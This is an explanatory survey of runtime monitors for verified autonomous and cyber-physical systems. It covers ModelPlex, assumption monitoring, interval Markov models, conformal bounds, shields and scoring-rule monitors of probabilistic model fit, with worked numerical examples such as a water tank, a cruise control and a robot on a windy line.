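This formula is the monitor. In operation, the computer inserts the readings and checks whether the formula is true. Each step of the derivation either keeps the condition equivalent or makes it stricter, so whenever the check passes, the model has a run that matches the readings.

Mitsch and Platzer show how easily an engineer could get this formula wrong when writing it by hand. The engineer might turn the step t := 0 into the condition t⁺ = 0, which would fail in every cycle that takes any time. The engineer might also forget that the level must be at or above zero at the start of the cycle as well as at the end.

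### What happens in each cycle

ModelPlex uses three monitors at different moments of the control cycle.

The *model monitor* runs when a new reading arrives and uses the formula above. Suppose the tank held 9 litres and the controller chose an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, well within the limit of 1. After a second the level should be 9.5 litres, but the sensor reads 9.8. The extra 0.3 litres came from a source the model does not contain, perhaps a leaking inlet valve. The tank has not overflowed, but the proof no longer covers it, so the fallback starts to drain it.

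The *controller monitor* runs after the controller has chosen a command and before the valve receives it. At a level of 9.5 the limit is 0.5, so the monitor blocks a command of 0.8, which would bring the level to 10.3. This monitor needs only the controller's part of the model, so its formula is shorter.

Even with both monitors, the tank can overflow. At a level of 9.5, a command of 0.5 passes the controller monitor. If the valve then leaks another 0.3 litres, the level reaches 10.3, and the model monitor reports the leak only after the tank has overflowed. The *prediction monitor* prevents this by checking that each command would be safe even if the true flow differed from the commanded flow by up to δ. The condition becomes x + (f + δ)·ε ≤ m. With δ = 0.3, it allows a commanded inflow of at most 0.2 at a level of 9.5, so the tank doesn't overflow even if the valve leaks another 0.3 litres.

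A model monitor that required x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ exactly would raise an alarm in almost every cycle, because no sensor is exact. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build the expected errors into the model before they derive the monitor. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 litres, the valve can let through 10% more than commanded, and the clock can run 5% slow. The highest safe inflow at a reading of 9.5 then falls from 0.5 to about 0.35. This restricts the controller, as any conservative model does, but here the model only has to cover everyday errors because the fallback handles the rare large ones.

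### What the proof covers, and the bound it needs

Mitsch and Platzer prove a theorem about each monitor. If the system started safely and every pair of readings since then has passed the model monitor, the system is safe now. If a command passes the controller monitor, the verified controller could have given it. If a command passes the prediction monitor, every state the system can reach before the next cycle still satisfies the invariant, as long as reality deviates from the model by no more than δ.

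Every method of this kind needs that last condition. Sensors deliver readings only at certain moments, and if the real system could deviate from the model without limit, it could become unsafe between readings. A fallback might not help either. The tank drains at 1 litre per second at most, so if a burst pipe adds 2 litres per second, the tank overflows whatever the controller does. Where engineers cannot justify a bound, ModelPlex still detects deviations at each reading, but the fallback is no longer guaranteed to keep the system safe.

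The bound is also an assumption about the world. A reading can show that it was too small, but no monitor can confirm it in advance, so engineers have to justify it with tests, as they do the disturbance bounds of a conservative model. Monitoring therefore still requires design-time work, although its advocates' strongest statements might suggest otherwise. However, it makes the unchecked assumption much smaller. Reality has to stay within δ of the model for only one cycle at a time, and the fallback has to work after that, whereas an unmonitored model has to be right for as long as the machine is in service.

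Most of the published evidence is about producing monitors rather than using them on machines. Mitsch and Platzer started from existing verified models of the tank, an adaptive cruise control, a speed-limit controller, the European train control system and a ground robot. Their newer theorem prover, KeYmaera X, automatically derived controller monitors for all of these except the train system, in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds each. The formulas contained 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operators, few enough to evaluate in every control cycle. Prediction monitors, which the guarantee about the next cycle depends on, were harder to produce. The study produced one only for the tank, using an older prover, and people had to do 31 of the 135 proof steps.

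Mitsch and Platzer also simulated a tank of capacity 1 with a control cycle of 2 seconds. After 4 seconds the controller monitor detected an unsafe command, and the fallback drained the tank. Between seconds 12 and 14 an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 per second added a tenth of the tank's capacity. The model monitor detected this at second 14, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing. They acknowledge that the fallback could prevent the overflow because the disturbance was small.

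### One description for the model checker and the monitor

ModelPlex deals with continuous physics. Many autonomous systems also have a layer of software that makes high-level decisions from simple facts such as "the road ahead is safe". *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to this layer. Its model checker runs the actual decision-making program and, whenever the program needs sensor input, tries each possible value in turn.

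Without assumptions about the surroundings, verification has to cover every combination of inputs. For example, a cruise control receives four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations to check each time. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe rules out 4 of them, but the proof then depends on real drivers behaving that way.

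In this approach, engineers write the assumptions once and use them for both model checking and runtime monitoring. They state them in a small language close to English, using rules such as "*when* the car believes this, it also believes that", "this comes *before* that" and "this action *causes* that". A compiler turns the rules into a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. For example, a simple trace expression might allow any number of events of type a, then one b, then c and d in either order. One program uses the formula to generate a model of the car's surroundings for the model checker, and another uses it to generate the runtime monitor. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula to describe what may come next. If the formula does not allow the next event, the monitor reports a violation.

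Writing the assumptions only once keeps engineers from proving the system safe under one assumption and monitoring a slightly different one, which is a common mistake. The translations of those assumptions into the proof and the monitor still have to be correct.

For the cruise control, Ferrando and colleagues checked that the car always eventually believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. Without assumptions, the check took 7,378 states and about 12 minutes. It took 2,947 states and four and a half minutes when they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit.

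A modified version of the program no longer overrides a driver who accelerates in an unsafe situation. The property is false for this version in general, because such a driver can keep the car from ever braking. The model checker still proved it because the proof assumed the first rule, that no driver accelerates in an unsafe situation. In a simulator, a driver who broke this rule could cause a crash. The monitor reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, but it could not prevent the collision because it was not connected to a fallback.

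The other rule is also doubtful. The cruise control accelerates towards the speed limit by itself, so the car can reach the limit without the driver touching the pedal. A monitor for this rule would raise an alarm on an ordinary drive. The alarm would be a nuisance on the road but useful in testing, because it would show engineers that their proof is about a car that behaves differently from their own.

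Ferrando and colleagues intend the method to work as a loop. If the monitor detects a violation during testing, engineers revise the trace expression and run the model checker again. The revised assumptions allow more behaviour, so the proof may now fail, in which case engineers have to change the program. If a violation occurs after deployment, there is no time for this, so a person or a fail-safe system has to take over.

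Their other case is a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, which patrols four waypoints on Mars and moves its camera mast and arm on the way. Without assumptions, the model checker ran out of memory and produced no proof. With nine rules as assumptions, such as that the command to open the mast opens it, the checker finished in 51 seconds after 10,438 states. The researchers then made the mast fail. After the command to open it, the trace expression allowed only one next event, the report that the mast was open. The rover's program turned the wheels instead, and the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor reacted to the wheel command, not the jammed mast, so it would have raised no alarm if the rover had waited.

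The monitors took an average of 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 milliseconds for the rover. The time per event did not increase over runs of about 500 events, and memory use hardly changed. Computing time is therefore not an obstacle to monitoring assumptions this simple.

### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can check only the information it receives. Sokolsky and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates the length of a route from GPS data. Each line of input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude. They wrote one version that reads the input number by number and another that reads it line by line, and considered what happens when the input format changes.

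Suppose a new sensor adds the altitude to each line. The number-by-number version reads the altitude as the next point's time and that point's actual time as its latitude. Latitudes must lie between −90 and 90, so the monitor soon raises a series of alarms. The line-by-line version ignores the extra number and works correctly. Now suppose the sensor stops sending line breaks. The number-by-number version is unaffected, but the line-by-line version treats the whole route as one line, uses only the first point, and returns a wrong distance without any alarm. Both versions are correct for the specified format and the same monitor formula applies to both, but whether it detects a violation depends on how the program reads its input.

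Often no sensor measures the important quantity, but a model can help to infer it. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta build monitors from a specification and a model of the system. Their example is a water heater. In each time step, the water warms by 10 to 20 degrees if the heater is on and cools by 10 to 20 degrees if it is off, staying between 0 and 100 degrees. A fault switches the heater off permanently. The monitor receives only the temperature and the switch-on command, and the specification requires that whenever somebody switches the heater on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees.

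Suppose somebody switches the heater on and the temperature reads 0, then 20, then 10. A monitor with the model can conclude that the water will never reach 100 degrees, because the water cooled, so the heater is off, and only a permanent fault could have switched it off. Without the model, the monitor could not reach a verdict, since the water might still get hot later. The model also allows early warning. If the specification allows seven steps to reach 100 degrees and the water is still below 40 after four, the monitor can report the violation three steps before it happens, because even the fastest heating adds only 60 degrees in the remaining three.

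The monitor checks all runs of the model that fit the readings so far. If every run satisfies the specification, the verdict is "conditionally true", and if every run violates it, "conditionally false". If some do and some don't, the verdict is "inconclusive". If no run fits the readings, it is "out of model". A jump from 20 to 50 degrees in one step would be "out of model", because the model does not allow water to heat that fast. "Conditionally false" and "out of model" call for different responses, because the first means that the heater has failed in a way its designers foresaw, while the second means that the designers' description is wrong and the monitor's inferences from it are no longer reliable.

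### Confidence in assumptions that nobody can observe

The monitors described so far give definite results, which works when sensor readings can settle whether an assumption holds. But a noisy sensor may not show for certain whether a vehicle started from a position that the proof covers, or whether a fin is stuck. (Assumptions about probabilities need a different, statistical monitor.) In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) propose a three-step method that estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates.

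To verify a system under explicit assumptions, engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to prove safety for each. The boxes where the proof succeeds form the assumption, which engineers then express as a logical combination of parts that monitors can estimate separately, such as "the vehicle started in the verified region *and* it moves as the model predicts".

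*Calibrate a monitor for each part.* A monitor is calibrated if its numbers match actual frequencies, so that among all the moments when it gives 0.8, the assumption holds in 80%. Raw monitors seldom achieve this. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, which replaces an output m by

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d))

and chooses c and d to fit recorded runs in which it is known whether the assumption held. Engineers can also weight the fit so that it penalises overconfidence more heavily than excessive caution.

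If safety depends on both parts and the monitors report confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives 0.72.

Multiplying the confidences in two assumptions requires a form of independence. Once the combined confidence is known, learning that one assumption holds must not change the probability that the other does. Ruchkin and colleagues found this approximately true in their experiments, and they regard it as a cautious simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. Heavy rain, for example, can weaken a car's brakes and blur its camera at the same time.

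How much a shared cause matters depends on how the assumptions combine. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If safety needs both, multiplying their probabilities gives 81%, which errs on the safe side because the true figure is 90%. But suppose the assumptions are that each of two redundant sensors works, and safety needs only one of them. Treating the sensors as independent then gives 99%, while the true figure is still 90%, so the estimated chance of failure is ten times too low. Redundant sensors are a common safety measure, so engineers would have to test for shared causes before relying on such a figure.

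If a system usually stays safe even when its assumptions fail, most alarms are false. Ruchkin and colleagues assume that the share of safe runs is at most e₁ among real runs that the model cannot reproduce, and at most e₂ among runs that the model can produce but that violate the assumptions. They prove that when the assumptions fail, the chance that the system is still safe is at most e₁ + e₂. With e₁ = 0.10 and e₂ = 0.05, at least 85% of such runs would be unsafe, which would justify a strong response to an alarm.

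Very cautious assumptions do poorly by this measure, though they may be good for a proof. Suppose a car's proof assumes that obstacles appear at least 60 m away, because the road might be wet. On a dry road, where the car needs only 35 m, most runs that violate the assumption are harmless, so e₂ is large.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles with neural-network controllers. The mountain car, a standard exercise in machine learning, has an engine too weak to climb a hill directly, so it must first gather speed on the opposite slope. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption covers its starting position and sensor errors, and the other is that the hill is the gentler of two possible hills. The underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. One assumption covers its distance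 and heading, and the other covers its movement, which a stuck fin disturbed in about a third of the runs.

When the assumptions failed, the mountain car was still safe in 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%, so a violation was a good sign of danger in both. The table shows how well each monitor separated safe from unsafe runs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

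| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions or position alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Movement model alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian combination of both | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Every combination predicted safety better than either monitor alone. The last two rules need recordings of both monitors running together, whereas the product lets teams develop and calibrate their monitors independently. The combined numbers were only roughly calibrated. The product's confidence differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by an average of about 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. In the output range where the product was most overconfident, its confidence was about 18 points too high for both vehicles.

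An overconfident monitor is dangerous, so the researchers repeated the experiment with calibration that penalised overconfidence more. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but raised the average error from 11 to 31 points, which in practice means many more false alarms. For the mountain car, the worst overconfidence hardly changed. The movement monitor became more cautious on average, but less so when it reported a confidence of 90% or more, which is when a system would be most likely to continue. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about whether the vehicle is safe.

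## The view that uncertainty about the model belongs inside the model

The monitors described so far compare the world with a fixed model. This is a problem if the model contains probabilities, because nobody knows their true values exactly. Suppose engineers record 10,000 control steps of a robot and count 10 failures. The obvious estimate is 0.001 per step, but a true rate of 0.0008 or 0.0013 could easily have produced the same record. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) conclude that engineers learn little from monitoring a single learned model, since they are nearly certain beforehand that the model is wrong and that an alarm is due.

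The alternative is to put the uncertainty into the model by replacing each probability with the range of values that the data allow. Engineers then accept a result only if it holds for every value in the range.

Small differences in the chance of failure per step add up. A chance of 0.001 per step gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, over 100 steps. If engineers know only that the chance per step lies between 0.0005 and 0.002, the total is between 4.9% and 18.1%. A robot whose risk must stay below 10% therefore meets the requirement under the single estimate but not under the range, since its risk could be as high as 18.1%.

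### The worst probabilities the data allow

An interval MDP is a Markov decision process in which the probability of each step from one state to another has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. The probabilities of the steps that can follow an action must still add up to 1. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treat the interval MDP as a special case of the robust MDP, in which the allowed probabilities can form any set, such as all distributions within a certain distance of an estimate.

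Let q(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal that a controller can guarantee from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash, and everywhere else

q(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s′) · q(s′),

where P can be any distribution that the bounds allow for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the controller picks the best action, knowing that an imaginary opponent will then pick the worst admissible probabilities.

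There are infinitely many admissible distributions, but finding the worst one takes only a short calculation. It gives every next state its lower bound and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the worst states and filling each up to its upper bound. Suppose a robot considers driving through a busy doorway:

| Outcome | Range | Chance of success afterwards | Worst admissible probability |
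|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Delay | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Safe passage | 0.60 to 0.85 | 1 | 0.65 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29. In the worst case, 0.04 of this goes to the crash, 0.20 to the delay and 0.05 to the safe passage. The guaranteed chance of success is therefore 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.65 = 0.80. Single estimates of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.77 would have given 0.87. If there is also a well-studied detour with a success probability between 0.82 and 0.84, a controller that uses the ranges takes the detour, while one that uses the single estimates drives through the doorway.

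The calculation is fast because the opponent chooses separately for each state and action. Suilen and colleagues explain that, under this condition, it usually doesn't matter whether the opponent must stick to one choice or may change it at every visit, so the result also covers probabilities that vary over time within their ranges. But separate choices can make the result too pessimistic. If a wet floor makes one doorway more dangerous and another safer, the opponent can still choose the worse value for both. Linking the ranges would rule out such impossible combinations, but it would make the problem computationally hard in general.

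### From counts to ranges

The Clopper–Pearson interval is a common way to get a range for a failure rate from data. For 10 failures in 10,000 steps, the range is about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the true rate were at the upper end, 10 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, 10 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the steps are independent, ranges built this way contain the true rate for at least 95% of the datasets engineers might have recorded.

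The width of the range depends heavily on the amount of data. One failure in 1,000 steps gives the same estimate of 0.001, but the range is now about 0.00003 to 0.0056. The risk of failure over 100 steps could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 43%.

A model usually contains many ranges, and the guarantee requires all of them to be right at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted error among them. A system with 16 states and 16 possible camera readings in each has 256 probabilities, so an overall error of 5% leaves about 0.02% for each range. For 10 failures in 10,000 steps, the smaller allowance raises the upper end of the range from 0.0018 to about 0.0028.

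### Learning while the machine runs

Engineers can also keep the model up to date after deployment. In *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation*, Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009) proposed sending data from the running system to a Bayesian estimator, which combines the data with the earlier estimate of the model's probabilities. In *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) described how a model checker then repeats its calculation with the new probabilities, and how the system changes its configuration if a requirement no longer holds.

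Suppose the robot with 10 failures in 10,000 steps records 8 more in its next 2,000 steps. The combined estimate rises to 18/12,000 = 0.0015, which means a 14% risk of failure over 100 steps. That is reasonable if the failure rate has been constant. But if a worn part has raised the rate to 0.004, the true risk is 33%, and the combined estimate misses most of the increase because it includes the old data.

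A change-point detector addresses this problem by looking for a moment when separate rates before and after fit the data much better than a single rate. The estimator can then drop the earlier data. *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking* (2020) combines such a detector with an estimator that produces ranges. In the example, the latest 2,000 steps alone give a range of about 0.0017 to 0.0079, or a risk between 16% and 55%. This range includes the true value but is so wide that the robot might have to slow down or stop until it has more data.

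Learning in operation also requires outcomes that the machine can observe. A robot can count how often it gets stuck, but it can count how often its camera gives the wrong position only if something else reveals the true one. Engineers therefore usually measure perception errors before deployment.

### Regions from past errors

Conformal prediction can bound a continuous quantity, such as the error in a position estimate, without assuming a formula for its distribution. Suppose engineers measure a camera's error in 99 test situations and sort the errors by size. If a 100th situation comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the earlier errors.

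With K past errors sorted from smallest to largest and a permitted failure probability δ, the bound is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If this position is greater than K, there is no finite bound, so a finite bound with 95% coverage requires at least 19 past errors.

The bounds for an autonomous system must hold for a whole run, but separate bounds for each moment quickly become too wide. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) calibrated on complete runs. They gave each region of the state space its own bound because a camera can be accurate in one place and inaccurate in another. They then calculated all the states the system could reach if its perception errors stayed within these bounds.

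On the mountain car, the bounds held throughout 94.7% to 96.1% of 2,000 test runs, against a target of 95%. The best version's sets of reachable states were 21% smaller than those from the best method with bounds that varied over time, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. The researchers blurred the images to simulate poor conditions, but they used the same kind of blur in the calibration and test runs. The results therefore show that the method works when operation resembles calibration, but not what happens when it differs.

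### Allowing for a shift

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two ways operation can differ from calibration. In the first, a new controller takes the robot to places that were rare in the calibration data, though the camera is as accurate in each place as before. Ranges estimated separately for each place remain valid, but a single conformal bound for all places may not. In the second, the camera is less accurate in the same place, for instance because of fog, and both methods can fail unless engineers have allowed for the change.

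Robust conformal prediction loosens the error bound to allow for a limited shift in the data. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, assume that the old and new distributions are at most a distance ε apart. One measure of this distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Under this measure, a shift of ε can raise the share of errors above the bound by at most ε, so engineers choose a bound that covers an extra share ε of the old data. With the 99 camera errors, an ε of 0.03 means using the 98th smallest error as the bound instead of the 95th. With an ε of 0.04, the bound is the largest error on record, and with 0.05 there is no finite bound.

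One example is a simulated F-16 whose altitude varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in operation. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.074. At any one moment, a band of ±3.8 feet covers 80% of the calibration data but only 73% of the operational data. Widening the band to ±4.6 feet, which covers 87.4% of the calibration data, raises operational coverage to 81%.

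Over 100 independent moments, however, the distance between the two distributions of whole flights is at least 0.44. A limit on the shift in whole flights would then give no finite bound at an 80% target. A limit on the shift in prediction errors can work better, because that shift is never larger than the shift in whole flights and may be much smaller.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues extended the method to groups of interacting machines and showed in a drone swarm simulator that it scales to them. They acknowledge that engineers often do not know ε exactly in advance and have to choose its value. The guarantee covers only shifts up to ε, so confidence in it depends on the reasons for believing that the real shift is smaller.

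### An interval model checked in a new environment

Engineers can collect data in the new environment and test whether the old ranges still fit, instead of choosing a limit on the shift. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine this test with verification in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. In their first case, a simulated agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting either of two barricades. The agent knows its own position but has only noisy estimates of the waypoint's.

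The researchers divided the agent's 12-by-12 area into 576 tiles, collected 200 estimates in each, and turned the counts into Clopper–Pearson ranges. They used the known controller and equations of motion to work out which tiles the agent could reach next. The result was an interval MDP with about 16,000 transitions. The model checker PRISM then computed the lowest success probability that the ranges allow. This probability was 69% from the corner farthest from the waypoint and 84% from the closest starting point they tested.

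To test the model in another environment, the researchers count how often each estimate occurs there in each tile and add 1 to every count. Each tile's counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of true probabilities is. The researchers then draw many random sets from this distribution. The share that falls within the tile's original ranges is the confidence that the old model still covers that tile, and the median across all tiles is the confidence for the whole system.

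The final claim has the form "with confidence 1 − γ, the system in the new environment succeeds with probability at least 1 − β". Wider ranges increase the confidence, because more environments fall within them, but they reduce the guaranteed success probability.

For four new datasets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the researchers had shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units, the confidence was zero, and the agent's actual success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but this was an easy test because every shift was larger than the 2-unit radius that counts as success. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model.

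Peper and colleagues' theorem about new environments also covers only the most cautious version of the method, which takes the minimum across tiles, whereas their experiments report the median. The median would stay above zero even if almost half of the tiles, including every tile next to a barricade, lay completely outside their ranges. They prefer the median because tiles with little data make the minimum unreliable. This is a practical reason, but the theorem still does not support the confidence figures they report.

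The guaranteed success probability also depended heavily on tile size. It was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% at 0.75 units and 99.98% at 0.5 units. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the main results, which also come from 0.5-unit tiles but range from 69% to 84%. In the original environment, the agent succeeded in every recorded run, so the main results are safe but very cautious. In a second case, the mountain car with noisy images, the guarantee was 99.9%, but this was for starting states close to the goal and at or near top speed.

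### Using the ranges to block actions

Scarbro and Mangal use interval models of perception to build a shield, a program that blocks actions that could violate a safety requirement while the system runs. In their setting, engineers know exactly how the system moves, but the system cannot observe its true state. The models' intervals describe how often its neural network produces each output in each state.

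Their worked example has two states, which we can picture as a corridor and a doorway. The shield starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the robot is in the corridor. The network then outputs "corridor", which it does with probability 0.7 to 0.9 in the corridor and 0.2 to 0.4 in the doorway. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of being in the corridor is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

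and the same calculation with the most favourable values gives 0.87. Suppose an action is safe only in the corridor, and the shield must be at least 60% sure that it is safe. The shield blocks the action, because 0.54 is too low. With the middle value of each range, the result would be 0.73, and the shield would allow the action.

The researchers compared this shield with one that uses single estimates, setting each to the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. They counted a run as stuck if the shield blocked every action.

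| Test system | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Grid with obstacles | Single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Grid with obstacles | Ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The ranges prevented failures in both systems. In the grid, where 50 states produce only three different readings, they also stopped many runs that would have ended safely. This can be a good trade for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop and wait, but not for a machine that is in danger when it stops.

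The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. At 95% confidence per action, the guarantee for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that for long runs the guarantee can become meaningless even when measured safety is high. Their method was also impractical for the two larger test systems, which had 82 and 344 states.

### What ranges cannot repair

Ranges can represent uncertainty about the numbers in a model but not about its structure. In Suilen and colleagues' definition of an interval MDP, a step between two states either does not exist or has a probability with a lower bound above zero. If the model of an inspection robot has no state for a jammed wheel, widening the ranges will not create one. Clopper–Pearson intervals help with outcomes that engineers have listed but never observed, but they give no range for outcomes that nobody listed. If a listed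 outcome never occurs in 200 trials, its 95% range still extends to 1.8%.

A missing state can also go unnoticed because the average failure rate is correct. Suppose the floor is wet one day in ten, and the robot fails only on those days, at a rate of 0.01 per step. The average rate is still 0.001, within the model's range of 0.0005 to 0.002. But on a wet day the risk over 100 steps is 63%, far above the model's worst case of 18.1%. More data of the same kind would only narrow the range around 0.001, so engineers have to notice that the floor matters and add it to the model.

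A more detailed model does not always make the ranges useful either. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) constructs a system for which the upper and lower bounds on a probability stay more than 0.9 apart, however finely engineers divide the state space. A result such as "between 4% and 96%" may be correct, but it is too wide to base a decision on.

The width of a range is an assumption about future conditions. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of a robot on a line of cells whose moves succeed with probability 0.75. Its model allows any probability from 0.65 to 0.85. Then a wind from the left raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. Both values are outside the range, so guarantees computed from the model no longer apply. A range from 0.55 to 0.95 would have covered this wind but would have made the model more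 conservative. The robot can record how often its moves succeed in each direction and use these counts to test the range while it drives.

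## How a running system can test its own probabilistic model

If the robot on the windy line tries to move right and slips left, its model isn't refuted, because the model gives each move a 15% to 35% chance of slipping. Even ten slips in a row are possible, with a probability of at most about 1 in 36,000. A single outcome refutes the model only if it has probability zero in the model. Otherwise a monitor has to gather evidence over many steps and decide when it has enough.

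A robot that takes ten steps per second could test its model 36,000 times an hour, so its monitor has to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Suppose it runs a standard statistical test after every step and raises an alarm at the first result that would have a chance of less than 5% if the model were right. The 5% applies to a single test, and each repetition adds another opportunity for a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, simulated a trial of a reading app that had no effect. One test at the end wrongly found an effect in 5.1% of the simulations, while testing 100 times along the way and stopping at the first positive result did so in 37.6%. If the tests never stop, a false alarm is certain to come eventually, as *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) explains, though with a strict threshold it can take extremely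 long.

### Scoring the model's predictions

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that measures how well a model predicts a system's behavior. The paper calls this fit between model and system "alignment". Before each step, the monitor looks up the model's probabilities for the next state. After the step, it uses a scoring rule to score the prediction against the outcome, then updates the average score.

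One common rule is the Brier score,

Σ (y(x) − o(x))²,

where the sum runs over all possible next states x, y(x) is the predicted probability of x, and o(x) is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. If the model predicts success with probability 0.75, a success scores (0.75 − 1)² + 0.25² = 0.125, and a slip scores 0.75² + (0.25 − 1)² = 1.125.

The Brier score is proper, which means that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. Some plausible rules are not proper. For example, a rule that scored each prediction by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, with higher scores being better, would favour exaggeration. If moves succeed 75% of the time, predicting success with probability 0.75 would score 0.625 on average, while predicting certain success would score 0.75.

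The average score depends partly on luck, so the monitor reports an interval around it. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals have the same fault as repeated tests, because each new interval is another chance to miss the true value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed a replacement. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each step, that are wide enough for all of them to contain the true value with 95% probability. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, applied such sequences to forecasts of weather and baseball, and Henzinger and colleagues adapted their method. The monitor's interval extends from the average score by

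ε = (√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g) / t

on each side. Here t is the number of steps, and N measures how much the scores have varied, as the sum of their squared distances from the earlier average. σ is the gap between the best and worst possible scores, which is 2 for the Brier score. The factor g = 2·ln(π·ln N/√6) + ln(2/δ) grows very slowly and depends on the permitted error δ.

If the robot's moves succeed 75% of the time and δ is 5%, the interval is about ±0.08 after 1,000 steps and ±0.02 after 10,000. An ordinary interval would be about ±0.03 after 1,000 steps, but it is valid only if the system checks it once, at a time fixed in advance.

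The method allows the system's probabilities to change over time, so the interval describes only how well the model has predicted so far. The model may predict better or worse in the next hour.

### Comparing two models

An average score is hard to interpret alone, because a wrong prediction can score well when outcomes are predictable. If moves to the right succeed with probability 0.75, a prediction of 0.75 scores 0.375 on average, where lower is better. When the wind raises the success rate to 0.95, the same prediction is wrong, but its average score improves to 0.175. A correct prediction of 0.95 would score 0.095.

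Henzinger and colleagues' differential monitor deals with this by subtracting a reference model's score from the tested model's score on the same steps. If the whole interval for the difference lies below zero, the tested model has predicted better than the reference, and if it lies above zero, it has predicted worse. The reference could be an older model that engineers trust but consider too cautious, or a uniform guess.

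This monitor was tested on eight Markov chains from the PRISM benchmark suite, a standard collection of probabilistic models. Each chain's probabilities were damaged in one of two ways, and the damaged model was compared with four references, including the true probabilities and uniform guesses. One way was to replace every probability with its reciprocal and rescale the results, making rare steps common. The monitor ranked these models below every reference after an average of 29 to 78 observations.

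The other kind of damage added random noise to each probability. In 28 of 32 comparisons, the monitor reached a decision after an average of 63 to 562 observations. In the other four, it reached no decision within 1,000 observations. Three of those four involved the smallest chains, with 4 to 13 states, where the noise changed little and the monitor could not distinguish the damaged model from the true one.

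Computing time was not an obstacle, since the monitor took about 260 microseconds per step on a laptop processor with a million possible outcomes. It stores only three running numbers.

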